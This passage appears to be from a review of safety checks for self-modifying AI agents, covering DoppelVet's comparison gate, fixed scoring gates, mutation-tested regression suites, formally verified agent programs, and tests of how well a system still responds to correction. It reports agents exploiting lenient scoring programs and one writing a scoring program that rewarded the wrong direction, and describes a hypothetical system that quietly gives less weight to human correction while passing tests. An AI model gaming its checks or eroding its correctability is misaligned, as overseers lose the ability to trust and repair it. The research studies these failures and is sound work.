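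Before accepting a change, DoppelVet checks for this problem by searching for an alternative that earns exactly the same score but behaves as differently as possible. It then runs both from the same starting point and asks a language model whether the proposed change is riskier. It asks twice, reversing the order the second time, and averages the answers. If it finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged.

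The researchers followed 464 starting programs through ten rounds of self-modification. They measured safety with the simulated worlds' hidden score, which penalises side effects such as disturbing the sushi. The table gives the share of starting programs with each outcome.

| How the system judged changes | Accepted a harmful change | Safety ever fell below its starting level | Safety ended below its starting level |
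|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and number of steps | 47.4% | 30.4% | 7.8% |
| A specialised safety model | 25.2% | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| One language model, no comparison | 19.4% | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| Four language-model critics, no comparison | 12.7% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| DoppelVet | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

DoppelVet also kept about 90% of the safe changes, so it did not achieve this by rejecting nearly everything. If the 464 programs were independent, the 3/n rule would put the rate of lasting harm below about 0.65%. But they came from only six simple worlds, and two of those had no pairs of changes that scored the same but differed in safety, so the evidence is weaker than 464 independent programs would provide.

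The benefit was much smaller in realistic tasks. When agents handled simulated conversations with shop and airline customers, they broke rules 34 times in 176 conversations if DoppelVet chose their stored notes, compared with 40 times under the original method. Duan and colleagues also point out that preferring one change to another does not show that either is safe. If both cause harm, the less harmful one may still be unacceptable.

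### Gates that the system cannot edit

Wang and colleagues offer a guarantee that applies only if the gate stays intact, so designers must either keep it fixed or allow only changes that preserve its limits. Wang and colleagues do not claim to solve the problem of who checks a gate that can change.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its instructions, tools and memory, while a separate, fixed program controls the scoring, the hidden tests and the budget. The program rejects a change if costs rise by more than half, or if performance on either the visible or the hidden tests falls by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If performance improves by more than 0.3, the change has to wait for a person to review it.

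A fixed gate prevents a system from weakening its standards, but it also applies a mistaken standard to every later version. In the experiment, agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round, without having to alter them. In one fully automatic run, an agent wrote a scoring program that rewarded changes in the wrong direction, and none of the system's checks caught the mistake. The experiment also provides little evidence about safety over many generations, since the only attempt to adopt a set of lessons the agent had written for itself exceeded the cost limit.

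Designers can improve the tests that a fixed gate uses. Pu and colleagues report that TeSearch, which uses mutation testing to choose a small set of tests, rejected 59.9% of revisions that changed a coding agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's existing tests. TeSearch's tests wrongly rejected only 4% of revisions that left behaviour unchanged. Even so, if each rejection is independent, the chance of rejecting five behaviour-changing revisions in a row is only about 8%. Many such revisions may be harmless or useful, so this figure may overstate the danger.

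### A proof that survives retraining

A proof can cover later versions that nobody has tested. *SEVerA* (2026) describes a way to build agents that combines formal verification with learning. A user first writes a specification. A language model then proposes components that call other models and place formal limits on their outputs, and it combines these components into a program. The program is written in a language such as Dafny, whose built-in verifier checks whether the program meets the specification. The system trains the models to perform better only after this check succeeds.

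The proof covers every possible setting of the adjustable numbers in the models the program calls. Suppose a program uses a model to calculate a customer's refund, and the specification forbids refunds above the purchase price. If the program replaces any larger output with the purchase price, the rule holds for every output the model could produce, so the proof remains valid however training changes the model.

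The proof, like the simple checking program that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, does not depend on what the network has learned. But it covers much less than most users want. The program could refuse a refund to a customer who deserves one, or pay one to a thief, and still meet the specification. The proof's guarantee holds only if the verifier is correct and the account of how the program runs is accurate. If the system rewrites the program itself, the new version needs a new proof.

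### How much of premise 5 remains

Premise 5 is much weaker if a fixed process outside the system tests each version on fresh, realistic tasks before anyone relies on it. Developers can then rule out common failures about as well as they can for ordinary software. Rare failures can still occur, as premise 3 implies, and selection may still favour versions that exploit the tests.

Some systems leave no time for such a gate. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A proof like SEVerA's can still ensure that a particular rule holds, as long as the agent cannot change the code that enforces it.

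Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) raise a different problem in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, which is that a test evaluates the present version of a system, while later versions depend on how the system learns. They describe a system that gradually gives less weight to human correction while still performing its main task well. It would pass the same tests as before but become harder and harder to repair. In a small artificial experiment, they found that a system's visible competence could stay almost unchanged while its response to correction weakened, but they have not shown this in a deployed system.

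They suggest giving the system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its later behaviour changes. This is also a test of behaviour, so the contrast in their title is too sharp. But it measures something ordinary release tests leave out, and developers could run it on a copy of each new version while they still have the old one to restore.
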